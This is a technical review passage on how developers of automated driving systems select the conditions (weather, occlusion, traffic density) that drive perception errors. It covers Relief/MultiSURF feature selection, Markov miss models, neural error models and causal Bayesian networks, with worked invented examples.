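*A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026), a competition entry, measures more directly what paired images add. It uses WeatherProof, a dataset of more than 174,000 images in which each clear image is paired with one of nearly the same scene in rain, fog or snow. The network assigns every pixel to one of ten classes. Its average overlap score was 0.69 after training on the clear images alone and 0.79 after training on the bad-weather images as well. The gain cannot come from new kinds of scene, though some of it might come from the larger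 number of training images. The result shows that bad-weather images are useful for training, but it does not measure how much rain harms a fixed detector, which is what an error model needs.

### What matched drives leave unmatched

WeatherProof's ten classes include roads, trees and buildings, but no cars or pedestrians. This points to a general weakness of matched collection, since repeating a route reproduces the buildings but not the traffic. If rain keeps pedestrians at home, the rainy drives will have fewer people to detect and less occlusion. A developer who wants to isolate rain's effect on the detector still has to adjust for distance and occlusion.

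Season can also confound weather comparisons. *Boreas* (2022) consists mainly of drives along one route near the University of Toronto over a full year, in sun, rain and falling snow. Its snowy drives may differ from its sunny ones in foliage as well as weather. Pairing drives from the same few weeks reduces the difference, though not always by enough. In *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from the same university, the vegetation and roadside machinery along a farm route changed substantially between two recording days a month apart.

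According to Lisus and colleagues, data from many roads make it hard to separate the effect of the road from that of passing conditions such as traffic and weather, while repeated drives along one road encourage developers to tune their software to that road. As a compromise, their dataset has 60 drives over nine routes, about six per route, covering 643 km. Many existing methods for tracking a vehicle's own position and movement performed much worse on the harder routes. But six drives per route are still few for studying weather, and only some of the routes have varied weather.

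On the farm route, the team also created dusty conditions deliberately, by having their car closely follow another vehicle in half of the ten drives. This gives dusty and clean drives along the same road. Anyone comparing them would need to check that each recording day includes both kinds, because otherwise the change in vegetation between the days could be mistaken for an effect of dust.

Fixed sensors remove differences in traffic. The Met Office's *how do autonomous vehicles react to the weather* (2024) describes a test site at Cardington in England where vehicle sensors have observed targets at various distances for more than two years, in fog, intense rain, cloud and direct sunlight, while other instruments measure the weather in detail. The targets stay the same as the weather changes, so the comparison is much cleaner than one between two drives. But fixed targets cannot show how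 rain affects the detection of a cyclist who emerges from behind a bus.

A dataset can also balance the conditions without repeating the route. *MUSES*, a driving dataset, covers various combinations of time of day and precipitation, with its 2,500 labelled images spread evenly among the conditions. This weakens the link between darkness and rain, so a developer can estimate their effects separately. The rainy and dry images may still show streets that differ in difficulty, so the developer also needs either matched locations or labels that describe the streets well enough to adjust for the differences.

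## Selecting conditions by statistical relevance

Matched and balanced drives help only with conditions that the team thought of before recording. A developer who already has recordings can instead label every object with many conditions and use a statistical method to find which ones accompany perception errors. Only those conditions become inputs to the error model. The developer doesn't need a theory of how occlusion or glare affects the detector, but also doesn't learn whether a selected condition causes errors or merely occurs alongside them.

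### Lists drawn up by engineers

Other builders of error models have chosen the conditions themselves. Piazzoni and colleagues name four factors that a designer should consider:

- **Position:** sensors have a limited range and blind spots.
- **Object properties:** large objects are easier to detect, and lidar and radar work less well on dark surfaces.
- **Occlusion:** a truck can hide a cyclist.
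- **Time:** objects move in and out of view, and filtering software carries information over from one moment to the next.

The fitted model uses position, occlusion and the previous detection result, but no object properties. Sadeghi and colleagues instead gave their model each object's position, velocity, turning rate, category, size and occlusion. They believed engineers know fairly well which factors matter to a detector, and they did not explore other combinations because the first gave promising results. They suggest that future work could learn automatically which inputs to use.

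Physics often supports such lists. If two cameras with focal length f are mounted a distance b apart, an object at depth z shifts by d = fb/z between their images. A small error δ in measuring the shift changes the estimated depth by about z²δ/(fb), so doubling the depth quadruples the error. An engineer can work this out without any recordings, and can also include rain in the list when every recording is dry.

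But a list can leave out conditions that affect a neural network and that a person would never think of. It can also include conditions that don't matter, and in a model that divides its data into cells, each unnecessary condition multiplies the number of cells to fill. Trying every combination is rarely practical, since 14 candidate conditions can form 16,384 sets. Redford and colleagues therefore score each candidate once, before fitting any model, with a method from the Relief family of algorithms.

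### Relief on six objects

Relief compares each object with similar ones. When two similar objects differ in occlusion, occlusion gains weight if the detector found only one of them and loses weight if it found both or missed both. The following six objects are invented.

| Object | Occlusion | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10 m | detected |
| B | 10% | 20 m | detected |
| C | 10% | 50 m | detected |
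| D | 40% | 20 m | missed |
| E | 50% | 40 m | missed |
| F | 30% | 60 m | missed |

The algorithm first divides each difference by the range of that condition, which puts the conditions on a common scale. Occlusion ranges over 50 percentage points and distance over 50 m, so A and B differ by 10/50 = 0.2 in each and by 0.4 in total.

It then takes each object in turn as the target and finds the most similar object with the same result and the most similar with a different result. These are known as the "nearest hit" and the "nearest miss", which is confusing here because "miss" also means an undetected object. For A, the most similar object with the same result is B, at a total difference of 0.4, and the most similar with a different result is D, at 1.0.

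Finally, it updates the weight W of each condition:

W ← W + (difference from the neighbour with a different result − difference from the neighbour with the same result) / m

Here m is the number of targets, and every weight starts at zero. The table shows the part in brackets for all six targets.

| Target | Same result | Different result | Occlusion | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | D | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
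| B | A | D | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| C | B | F | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| D | E | B | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |
| E | D | C | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |
| F | E | C | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |

The occlusion column sums to 2.4, so its weight is 2.4/6 = 0.40. The weight of distance is −1.4/6 = −0.23. Weights range from −1 to 1, and a clearly positive weight marks a condition as relevant, so the developer would keep occlusion and drop distance.

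Suppose that the camera faced the sun whenever it recorded D, E or F, and never when it recorded A, B or C, but that glare has no effect on this detector. Adding glare as a yes-or-no condition doesn't change any object's neighbours, because it adds 1 to every difference between a detected and a missed object and nothing to the others. Glare therefore gets a weight of exactly 1, the highest possible, and Relief ranks this harmless condition above the one that caused the misses.

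Part of that gap comes from how the conditions are recorded. If annotators had only recorded whether occlusion was above 25%, its weight would also be 1. Urbanowicz, Olson and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking Relief-Based Feature Selection Methods for Bioinformatics Data Mining*, note that this way of measuring differences can undervalue numerical conditions when the data also contain yes-or-no ones. But even on the same scale, occlusion and glare would tie, and the developer would keep both. According to Urbanowicz and colleagues, Relief methods do not remove redundant variables, so users who want that need a separate method. Redford and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they would rather include an irrelevant condition by accident than exclude a relevant one. That is sensible for forecasting, but a tester who switches on glare alone would be using a model that has learned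 to associate glare with misses.

Relief can find conditions that matter only in combination. Suppose a detector misses dark cars against dark walls and white cars against white walls, but detects dark cars against white walls and white cars against dark walls. If all four combinations are equally common, the detector misses half the cars of each color and half the cars against each type of wall, so neither condition looks relevant on its own. Relief would compare a dark car against a dark wall with another such car, which is also missed, and with a car that differs in only one of the two conditions, which is detected. With enough cars of each kind, both conditions gain weight.

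### MultiSURF

With only one neighbour of each kind, a single labelling mistake can change the result. A later version, ReliefF, averages over several neighbours of each kind, usually ten, but the user must choose how many. MultiSURF, which Urbanowicz and colleagues introduced, sets a different radius around each target. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the target's differences from all other objects and uses every object closer than the mean minus half a standard deviation.

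In the example, object B differs from the others by 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2. Their mean is 0.8 and their standard deviation 0.33, so the radius is 0.63. MultiSURF would therefore compare B with A, C and D, while the original Relief used only A and D.

Urbanowicz and colleagues compared 13 selection methods on 2,280 simulated datasets and found MultiSURF the most reliable across different types of problem. Redford and colleagues chose it for that reason, and because they considered it more sensitive than other methods to interactions among three or more conditions. However, Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection* that many of the earlier datasets had only 20 variables, which led to misleading speculation about complex interactions. Later tests with 100 variables showed that Relief methods, which include MultiSURF, could not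 detect pure interactions of four or five variables. Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues also compared methods on 2,310 simulated datasets, where a new variant that gives closer neighbours more weight did best when they counted interactions of up to three variables.

These comparisons used mostly simulated genetic data, in which each row represents a separate individual. Rows from a driving video are quite different, which affects the choice of cutoff.

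### The cutoff

An irrelevant condition can get a positive weight by chance, so the developer needs a minimum weight τ for accepting one. Redford and colleagues used τ = 1/√(αn), where n is the number of objects and α = 0.2. They justified this choice with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity falls far from its mean.

The final weight W is the average of n contributions, one from each target, and each contribution lies between −1 and 1. If the condition is irrelevant, the contributions should average zero, and none can have a variance greater than 1. If they are also independent, the variance of W is at most 1/n. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

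P(|W| ≥ τ) ≤ Var(W)/τ² ≤ 1/(nτ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for τ gives τ = 1/√(αn). For 10,000 objects and α = 0.2, the cutoff is 1/√2,000, or about 0.022. An irrelevant condition would have at most a 20% chance of passing.

Redford and colleagues call α the false discovery rate, which normally means the share of irrelevant conditions among those selected. The inequality instead limits the probability of selecting each irrelevant condition. With ten irrelevant candidates, the expected number selected could be as high as two.

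A more serious problem is that consecutive video frames are not independent. The calculation for the roundabout data gave a correlation of about 0.94 between detection results in successive frames. MultiSURF compares every object with every other, and to keep memory use manageable, the team ran its analysis of misses on a random 20% of the training data. Such a sample spreads the frames out, but many of them still show the same cars. If the contributions to W are as strongly correlated as the detection results, the variance of W is larger by a factor of

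1 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.94/(1 − 0.94) ≈ 7.3

so 10,000 objects are worth only about 1,400 independent ones. The same formula then gives a cutoff of 0.06, nearly three times as high. Chebyshev's inequality is usually very cautious, which leaves some margin for error, but the 20% guarantee no longer holds.

Repeated frames can also inflate the weights. In a one-in-five sample, the same car appears about every sixth of a second, usually with the same result. Its most similar neighbour with the same result is therefore often the same car, with exactly the same width, whereas the most similar one with a different result is more likely to be another car with a different width. Width then gains weight even if it has no effect on detection. MultiSURF's larger neighbourhoods reduce this effect but don't remove it. A developer could avoid it by comparing only objects from different traversals.

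### What the method selected

Five AI's results appear in a patent application, not a peer-reviewed study, and they concern one detector at one roundabout. The candidates were the position, orientation, size and type of each object, how much of it was hidden, and how much of it lay outside the camera's view. The method selected these conditions for each type of error:

| Error in | Selected conditions |
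|---|---|
| Sideways position | sideways position, distance, viewing angle, occlusion |
| Height above the ground | vertical position, object height |
| Depth | all three position coordinates, distance, occlusion |
| Object height | height, type |
| Object width | width |
| Object length | height, width, length, type |
| Orientation | all three components of orientation |

An engineer working from a general list of conditions would probably have expected distance to affect all three position errors, but the data showed that it did not affect the vertical one. Redford and colleagues suggest that this is because the perception system assumes that every object stands on flat ground. The table also shows that sideways position, distance and viewing angle are largely redundant. The team kept distance and angle, which worked as well as the three coordinates and needed fewer cells.

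Distance clearly matters for misses. The miss rate was 54% overall but only 9% within 20 m. Yet distance came third in the MultiSURF ranking. The strongest predictor was whether the detector had missed the same object in the previous frame, followed by occlusion. When the team left out the previous result and looked for conditions associated with changes in detection, occlusion, distance and viewing angle ranked highest. However, every candidate passed the cutoff, so the test ranked the conditions without narrowing them down. The repeated frames may be part of the reason.

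### Two Markov models

Redford and colleagues then built two Markov models of misses, in which the probability of the next result depends only on the current state. The first model uses only the previous detection result. It includes the 98% probability that a miss repeats, the 96% probability that a detection repeats, and a 65% probability of a miss for an object that has just come into view. In this model, a run of misses lasts 47 frames, or 1.6 seconds, on average.

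The second model adds occlusion. The table gives the probability of a miss in the current frame and the number of training examples it is based on.

| Current occlusion | Missed before | Detected before | Newly in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 95% of 3,392 | 2% of 10,388 | 40% of 1,090 |
| Somewhat occluded | 97% of 10,870 | 4% of 9,200 | 57% of 2,130 |
| Largely occluded | 98% of 12,301 | 15% of 1,626 | 83% of 1,237 |
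| Fully occluded | nearly 100% of 12,692 | 39% of 111 | 96% of 743 |

The team compared the models on data it had not used to fit them. Each model's score is the sum, over all objects, of the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual result. A result assigned a probability of 98% adds 0.02 and one assigned 2% adds 3.9, so lower scores are better. The model without occlusion scored 10,197 and the one with occlusion scored 9,189.

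Applying the same score to the training counts gives a similar improvement of about 1,040 points. Nearly half of it comes from objects that had just come into view, which make up only 8% of the examples. Once the detector has found or missed an object, the previous result already contains much of the information that occlusion would provide.

Some cells contain few examples. Only 111 examples show a fully occluded object that the detector had found in the previous frame, and these may come from a handful of vehicles because frames are so similar. In another 27 cases, the detector found a fully occluded object that it had missed in the previous frame. Redford and colleagues suspect that some of these are matching errors, because a detector shouldn't find a completely hidden object.

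Adding distance would make this much worse. Ten distance bands would turn the 12 cells into 120, and six viewing angles would raise that to 720, with an average of about 90 highly correlated examples each. For position errors, Redford and colleagues start every cell with an estimate from the geometry of the two cameras, weighted as a single observation. In the model by Piazzoni and colleagues, the average of the neighbouring cells also influences cells that contain data, but it has less influence on cells with more data.

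Leaving distance out has its own cost. If an object stays fully visible, the probabilities in the second model lead to a long-run miss rate of

P(detected → missed) / [P(detected → missed) + P(missed → detected)] = 0.021/(0.021 + 0.047) ≈ 31%

The model misses a fully visible car 31% of the time and an object that stays largely occluded 87% of the time. It applies the 31% rate even to a car that a tester places 15 m ahead, although the detector missed only 9% of all objects within 20 m, including partly hidden ones. The 31% is higher because it is an average that includes many distant cars. If the occluded cars in the recordings were typically farther away, distance also explains part of the increase from 31% to 87%.

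### The previous result as a stand-in

Because this detector has no memory, a miss in one frame could not have caused a miss in the next. Something else must have caused both:

miss in the previous frame ← hidden condition → miss in the current frame

Redford and colleagues divide the world into an observed part, which the annotations describe, and an unobserved part. Because the unobserved part changes smoothly, earlier outputs provide information about it. Dark paint or lens flare, for example, will probably still be there in the next frame.

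Position errors behave in the same way, so the team added a small random change to the previous error instead of drawing a new error for every frame. These changes can add up and make the simulated car drift farther and farther from its true position. To prevent this, the team made the change depend on the current error, so that a large error tends to shrink.

Using the previous result as a stand-in for hidden conditions makes simulated errors last for a realistic time. This matters because a car that vanishes for one frame in every three poses a different problem for a planner than one that vanishes for a whole second. But the stand-in becomes unreliable when the tester changes a condition during a run. Suppose a van hides most of a car, the detector misses the car, and then the van moves away. According to the table, the car still has a 95% probability of being missed in the next frame,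 and the model takes an average of 21 frames, or 0.7 seconds, to find it. A vehicle travelling at 20 miles per hour covers more than 6 m in that time.

The real detector has no memory, so it might find the car as soon as the van moves. Many of the fully visible objects that it kept missing in the recordings were probably too far away or too dark, which a moving van would not change. The model cannot distinguish these objects from a car that the detector missed only because of the van. Recording each object's distance and paint would weaken the link between successive results and make the delay more realistic.

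For perception systems that track objects over time, an arrow from one result to the next would be correct, because the software uses its earlier output. A developer then has to separate the effect of this memory from that of lasting hidden conditions, and the recorded sequence of hits and misses may not be enough to do so.

### Adding and dropping conditions

Redford and colleagues describe selection as a loop. The developer fits a model with an initial set of conditions and compares its predictions with errors not used for fitting. If the predictions are worse than expected for some kind of data, such as cars beside parked lorries, the developer looks for a condition that might explain this, labels it, adds it to the model and refits the model. The developer drops conditions that are not statistically significant.

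Part of this work is manual. According to the application, someone has to inspect the failures and think of new conditions, because the annotations will not contain everything that affects the detector. MultiSURF can only rank existing labels, which in this case did not include rain or darkness.

The loop can also stop too early. In the invented rain example, the weather-only model predicts the right overall miss rates on new recordings with the same mix of roads, so nothing seems to be missing. The developer can find the mistake by checking the predictions separately for open roads and crowded streets, but only if someone suspects that road type matters and labels it. Testing the model on a different mix of roads would also expose the error.

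Repeating the loop on the same test data creates another risk. After 20 attempts, the surviving conditions may have passed partly by luck. A final set of drives that played no part in the selection would give a fairer score.

A good score on those drives would only show that the model predicts well. Redford and colleagues warn that Relief finds correlations but doesn't explain how or why a condition is connected with the errors. Relief can select mediators, such as drops on the lens, and common effects, such as hard braking. It can also drop a confounder that is weakly connected with misses but strongly connected with rain. A tester who wants to know how changing the rain would affect misses needs that confounder in the model.

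### Giving a neural network the whole scene

With a neural network, the builder can skip selection and supply every available condition, and the network learns which ones to use. The data also don't have to be divided into cells, so the network can treat 49 m and 51 m as nearly the same distance instead of putting them in separate bands.

An early example is *Using Drones as Reference Sensors for Neural-Networks-Based Modeling of Automotive Perception Errors* (2020), in which Krajewski and colleagues modelled a lidar system with ground truth from a drone hovering over an intersection, because vehicles do not hide one another when seen from above. Their network took the full description of a vehicle's true state and returned the mean and spread of the lidar's errors. The data covered eight hours at one intersection and included only vehicles that the lidar had detected, so the network did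 not model misses. They adapted the training to get consistent results where data were sparse, and handled the persistence of errors separately.

Redford and colleagues also describe networks that take condition variables as additional inputs. In a related European application, they propose processing several objects at once so the model could learn that errors on neighbouring cars tend to occur together. A map of the scene could help the model place false positives where they are physically plausible.

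In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) built such a model and tested it on real driving data. Its input is a map and the true position, heading, size, motion and type of every object in the scene. Random internal variables represent different patterns of error, so the same scene can produce different object lists. They trained the model to imitate three camera-based detectors and compared it with simpler models, most of which process one object at a time. They measured how closely each model imitated a detector mainly by the gap between the precision of the model's output and that of the real detector, added up over the range of detection rates.

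| Detector | Gap, best simpler model | Gap, EMPERROR | Collisions with real detector | Collisions with EMPERROR | Collisions after search for bad errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.052 | 0.038 | 3.40% | 3.56% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 0.068 | 0.046 | 3.20% | 3.36% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 0.066 | 0.056 | 3.40% | 3.58% | 6.28% |

Hanselmann and colleagues report these improvements as 26%, 32% and 15%. A planner also behaved much the same with the real detector's output as with the model's most likely output. In both cases, its planned path collided with another object in about 3.5% of scenes. When the team searched for plausible errors that would cause a collision, the collision rate rose by up to 85%.

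Much of the gain comes from modelling false positives, which the simpler models cannot produce. When the team removed this ability from the model for DETR3D, its gap rose from 0.038 to 0.051, almost the same as the best simpler model's. For orientation errors, some simpler models were slightly better. The results therefore support modelling false positives, but are weaker evidence that a network given the whole scene attributes errors to the right conditions.

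More inputs did not always help. Giving one of the simpler networks a visibility label improved its imitation of DETR3D's velocity errors but made the other three measures slightly worse, and adding the map made all four worse. These results do not contradict Five AI's finding that occlusion predicts misses, because the measures and detectors are different. But they show that a network with limited data can fail to make good use of a relevant condition.

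Whether a network removes confounding depends on its inputs and on the combinations of conditions in its training data. It can learn the separate effects of distance and occlusion if it receives both as inputs and the data include cases where each varies while the other stays the same. Hanselmann and colleagues do not give their model weather or lighting. One of its internal variables may represent rain, but a tester has no way to select rain.

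In the invented rain example, a network that is given only the layout of the road would learn a miss rate of 7.5% for open roads and 31% for crowded streets. These are good averages for the recorded mix of weather. But the true rate on a crowded street in the rain is 40%, and the network would still return 31%, with no sign that an input was missing. If it were also given the weather, it could learn all four rates.

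If no recordings combined rain with crowded streets, the network would still return a figure for that combination, based on patterns learned from other scenes. A table of cells makes the gap visible, and Redford and colleagues value their simpler model partly because they can inspect the training data behind each cell. A developer who prefers a network can check for such gaps by counting the recordings for each combination of conditions before using the network's predictions.

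## Drawing the causal structure before fitting the model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding vehicles to a simulated street should raise the miss rate, and has 2,000 labelled objects, half from dense traffic and half from light traffic. In these invented data, 60% of the objects in dense traffic are occluded, compared with 20% in light traffic. The detector misses 40% of the occluded objects and 10% of the others in both kinds of traffic. Its overall miss rate is therefore 28% in dense traffic and 16% in light traffic, a difference of 12 percentage points.

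At least three causal structures fit these figures.

| Structure | Possible reason | Effect of adding vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| density → occlusion → miss | vehicles hide one another | 12 points more misses |
| density ← occlusion → miss | blind corners hide objects and also make drivers slow down and queue | none |
| density ← narrow street → occlusion → miss | narrow streets concentrate traffic and have more parked cars that hide objects | none |

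Occlusion is a mediator between traffic density and missed detections if vehicles hide one another, a confounder if blind corners cause the queues, and only correlated with density if narrow streets cause both. All three structures imply that density and misses are unrelated among objects with the same occlusion, as they are in the data, so more recordings would not help the developer choose between them. MultiSURF would not help either, because it works from the same labels.

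Someone who knows traffic would readily choose the first structure, because vehicles hide one another. The answer is either 12 points or zero depending on the structure, and the recordings don't contain the knowledge needed to choose the right one. This is the main argument for asking experts to draw the structure before anyone fits a model.

### Triggering conditions

Safety engineers call conditions that bring out a system's weaknesses "triggering conditions". The international standard ISO 21448 requires developers to identify and evaluate potential triggering conditions. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. In *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, a lecture from the German Aerospace Center, Neurohr (2023) describes a triggering condition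 as a feature of the driving situation that sets off a system reaction and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. His examples include fog, glare and gravel. In this report's terms, a triggering condition is usually one value of a condition variable, such as "heavy" for occlusion.

The standard describes a chain of events. The weakness exists from design time, the triggering condition activates it on the road, and the vehicle behaves hazardously. Harm follows if the situation is dangerous and nobody regains control. Neurohr points out that experts can evaluate such linear chains qualitatively but run into problems when they try to attach probabilities. One reason is that a single line from fog to collision cannot include a confounder, which influences two other variables.

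He proposes causal diagrams, which can branch. One of his examples has five variables with abstract names. With names from perception, its arrows are:

- road type → traffic density and occlusion
- weather → traffic density and misses
- traffic density → occlusion and misses
- occlusion → misses

To measure the effect of occlusion on misses, a developer has to adjust for traffic density, which influences both. But adjusting for density alone is not enough if traffic is dense both in cities and in rain. Among the recordings of dense traffic, those from country roads will then mostly be rainy, so holding density fixed links road type to weather and distorts the comparison. The developer can break this link by also adjusting for either road type or weather. Software can work out which variables to adjust for from the diagram's arrows alone, before anyone has collected data.

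### A network for missed objects

A Bayesian network attaches a table of probabilities to each variable in a diagram, with one row for every combination of the variables that point to it. For *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, two experts on lidar perception supplied this structure:

weather → road condition → reflection → false negative

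weather → illumination → reflection

occlusion → false negative

truncation → false negative

Truncation means that part of the object is outside the sensor's view. The team decided not to have an algorithm find the structure, because the number of possible causal diagrams grows too quickly with the number of variables, reaching more than 1.1 billion for seven, and several diagrams can imply the same independences.

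The team calculated the probabilities from the data by dividing the number of missed objects by the number of all objects for each combination of truncation, occlusion and reflection. The recordings contained about 20,000 instances, mostly from highways near Stuttgart. The team divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 m and gave each cell its own tables. With a range of 140 m to the front and rear and 50 m to each side, there are 140 cells, with about 140 instances each on average. If occlusion has three levels and truncation and reflection have two each, that leaves about 12 instances per combination. Some cells had a miss rate of zero while neighboring cells had much higher rates, and the experts asked for more data.

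The team used the network to map the miss rate around the car, overall and under particular conditions. The rate was lower near the car and higher for largely occluded objects. The team then asked, "What causes the FN (false negative) rate?" They answered with the probabilities of heavy occlusion and of daylight given a miss. These conditional probabilities don't measure the effects of interventions, because a condition can be common among misses without causing them, as with dry weather in the rain example.

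The effect of an intervention on occlusion is

P(miss | do(occlusion = heavy)) − P(miss | do(occlusion = none))

In the experts' diagram, no arrow points to occlusion, so nothing confounds its effect on misses. Each term then equals the ordinary miss rate among objects with that level of occlusion. If the diagram is right, the team had already answered its question with the maps for largely occluded and fully visible objects. Weather, however, influences illumination and also affects misses through the road condition, so estimating the effect of illumination requires adjusting for weather.

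The paper also reports that the network predicted misses from recorded conditions with an accuracy of 75.4% for weather, 71.6% for occlusion, 76.1% for road condition and 76.3% for reflection. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always predict the more common result. The team adds that training and test data often come from the same places and from continuous recordings, which can make accuracy look too high. Even accurate predictions would not confirm the direction of an arrow in the causal graph.

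### Searching for conditions the experts forgot

The diagram relied on the two experts having thought of everything important. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, tested this assumption by looking for scenes that the network explained badly.

They fitted the tables to a random 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. For each test object, they looked up the probability that the network had assigned to the actual result. They calculated a p-value, the share of training objects with results at least as improbable. If more than 5% of the objects in a scene had p-values below 5%, they passed the scene to the experts, who therefore had to review only about 3.7% of the test scenes.

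For misses, the experts examined 62 scenes. They found no new explanation for 29 and possible triggering conditions in the other 33. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) 11 times, and driving context (urban or highway) 7 times. Other suggestions included cars loaded on a trailer and mistakes in the ground truth.

The team then added candidates with available labels to the network, refitted it and counted the badly explained scenes again.

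| Change to the network | Change in badly explained scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| traffic density → miss | −24.5% | accepted |
| traffic density → occlusion | −49.5% | accepted |
| traffic density → reflection | +7.8% | rejected |
| driving context → miss | −4.2% | inconclusive |
| vehicle activity → miss | +29.0% | rejected |
| truncation removed | +0.5% | inconclusive |

The role of driving context remained unclear because the data contained only 863 urban points, compared with 199,645 from highways. The experts could reject a result that looked good numerically. They could also propose conditions that nobody had labelled, whereas an algorithm that learns the structure from data can only use the columns in its dataset.

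The two new arrows make traffic density a confounder for the effect of occlusion, and occlusion a mediator for the effect of traffic density. The miss rate among largely occluded objects no longer equals the effect of occlusion, because it also includes some of the effect of dense traffic. A developer has to adjust for density to isolate the effect of occlusion, but should not adjust for occlusion when estimating the total effect of density.

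The percentages make the evidence for these arrows look stronger than it is. The p-values rank test objects against the training data, so about 5% of the objects will fall below the cutoff with any diagram if the two datasets are similar. The number of badly explained scenes therefore depends partly on how these objects are spread among the scenes. Redford and colleagues' score, the sum of the negative logarithms of the predicted probabilities, measures more directly whether a new variable improves predictions.

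Neither score can show that traffic density is a cause. Adee and colleagues concede that density may not be a true confounder and that a missing variable may explain its apparent effect.

### Building a causal model of a slippery road

Koopmann and colleagues describe a more formal way to build a diagram. Their main example is grip, but a developer could follow the same steps for occlusion and misses.

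1. Turn the condition into a yes-or-no variable. Here, friction between tyres and road counts as reduced if its coefficient is at most 0.4.
2. Choose a measure of danger. The team combined two ratios, the "brake threat number" and the "steer threat number", which divide the acceleration that the driving task requires by the acceleration available. A value above 1 means that the vehicle cannot brake or steer hard enough.
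3. Limit the context. The example applies to curved roads and junctions without roadworks or other vehicles that affect the car.
4. Draw the variables and arrows. The diagram has about 40 variables, from air temperature and road surface to planned steering.
5. Use software to find an adjustment set, and check that someone can measure everything in it.

The software returned nine variables: the type, temperature, pressure and wet grip of the tyres, wheel slip, slip angle, speed, planned steering and planned acceleration. Weather and road surface also affect friction, but they are not on the list because the nine variables already block every path through which either could distort the comparison. The diagram therefore saves a lot of data collection.

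This saving depends on the arrows the experts left out. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one because, as Koopmann and colleagues explain, a missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow only allows for one. For example, if rain affected the brakes in a way the diagram did not include, the nine variables might not be enough.

The team left calculating the effect of reduced friction for future work. In the 2025 journal version, Koopmann and colleagues measure danger with the brake threat number.

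They did calculate results for a small invented example about heavy rain and braking distance, coding a short distance as 0 and a long one as 1. Forcing heavy rain to occur raised the expected value by 0.2, or by a factor of 1.5, so the probability of a long braking distance rose from 40% to 60%.

The example also shows how a wrong model can pass a simple test. The team invented a "real" model and an expert's imitation of it that gave heavy rain the correct frequency but different causes. Comparing only the frequency of heavy rain gave a difference of 0. Comparing how rain depended on other variables gave 0.0141, and comparing the strength of causal influences gave 0.0181, so both of these measures revealed the mistake. There is no threshold for an acceptable difference yet, and the team regards the measures as guidance for experts. A model could also reproduce every correlation and still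 predict the wrong result for an intervention.

### When correlation leads to the wrong repair

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with consequences for engineering. The paper classes both of the studies Gansch worked on with Adee as using a causal structure but only correlational inference.

In the example, weather affects both the luminance (brightness) of objects and the camera's miss rate. All the numbers are invented, and the table gives the miss rates that follow from them.

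| Luminance | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

Bright objects have the lowest observed miss rate because most of them appear in sunshine, when the camera performs well anyway. Within any one kind of weather, objects of medium luminance have the lowest miss rate. An engineer who trusted the correlation might add software to brighten the images, which would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting the images towards medium brightness instead would lower it to 5.39%. The example assumes that brightening an image affects the detector in the same way as brighter light in the scene, which an engineer would have to check for a real camera.

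### Fault trees and independent causes

Many safety engineers use fault trees, which trace a failure back to basic events through "and" and "or" gates. Gansch and colleagues compared a fault tree with a causal Bayesian network for a constructed two-sensor perception system.

In the fault tree, small or largely occluded objects are difficult for sensor 1. They make up 28% of all objects, and the sensor misses 5% of them, or 1.4% of the total. Distant objects in dense traffic are difficult for sensor 2. They make up 12%, and the sensor misses 7% of them, or 0.84% of the total. The combined system fails when both sensors miss the same object, so its miss rate is

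0.014 × 0.0084 ≈ 1.2 in 10,000

This multiplication is correct only if the basic events are independent. In traffic they are not, because vehicles hide one another. In the network, 15.4% of objects in dense traffic are largely occluded, compared with 5.4% in light traffic. Dense traffic makes detection harder for both sensors at once. A fault tree with independent basic events cannot include this common cause. It equates the miss rate among occluded objects with the effect of occlusion, because it has no variable that could confound occlusion and misses.

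In the network, traffic density and object size confound the effect of occlusion. According to its probability tables, the system misses 5.8 in 10,000 largely occluded objects and 0.75 in 10,000 fully visible ones, a ratio of nearly eight. If someone could set the occlusion without changing the traffic or the objects, the rates would be 3.7 and 0.94 per 10,000, a ratio that Gansch and colleagues report as 3.95. The simple comparison therefore makes the effect of occlusion look about twice as large as it is.

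Confounding also changes which condition seems most important. Engineers often rank basic events by Birnbaum importance, which measures how much the probability of failure rises as an event becomes more likely. The table gives it in misses per 10,000 objects. The last column is calculated from the network's probabilities, using miss rates under intervention instead of the observed ones.

| Condition | Fault tree | Network, observed | Network, intervention |
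|---|---|---|---|
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Heavy occlusion | 3.36 | 4.39 | about 2.2 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | 3.35 |

Occlusion ranks third in the fault tree. In the network, it ranks first if engineers use the observed rates but last if they use interventions. The other three values stay the same because nothing in the diagram influences those conditions. An engineer who moved from a fault tree to a network without changing the calculation would therefore spend money on occlusion first, when it should come last.

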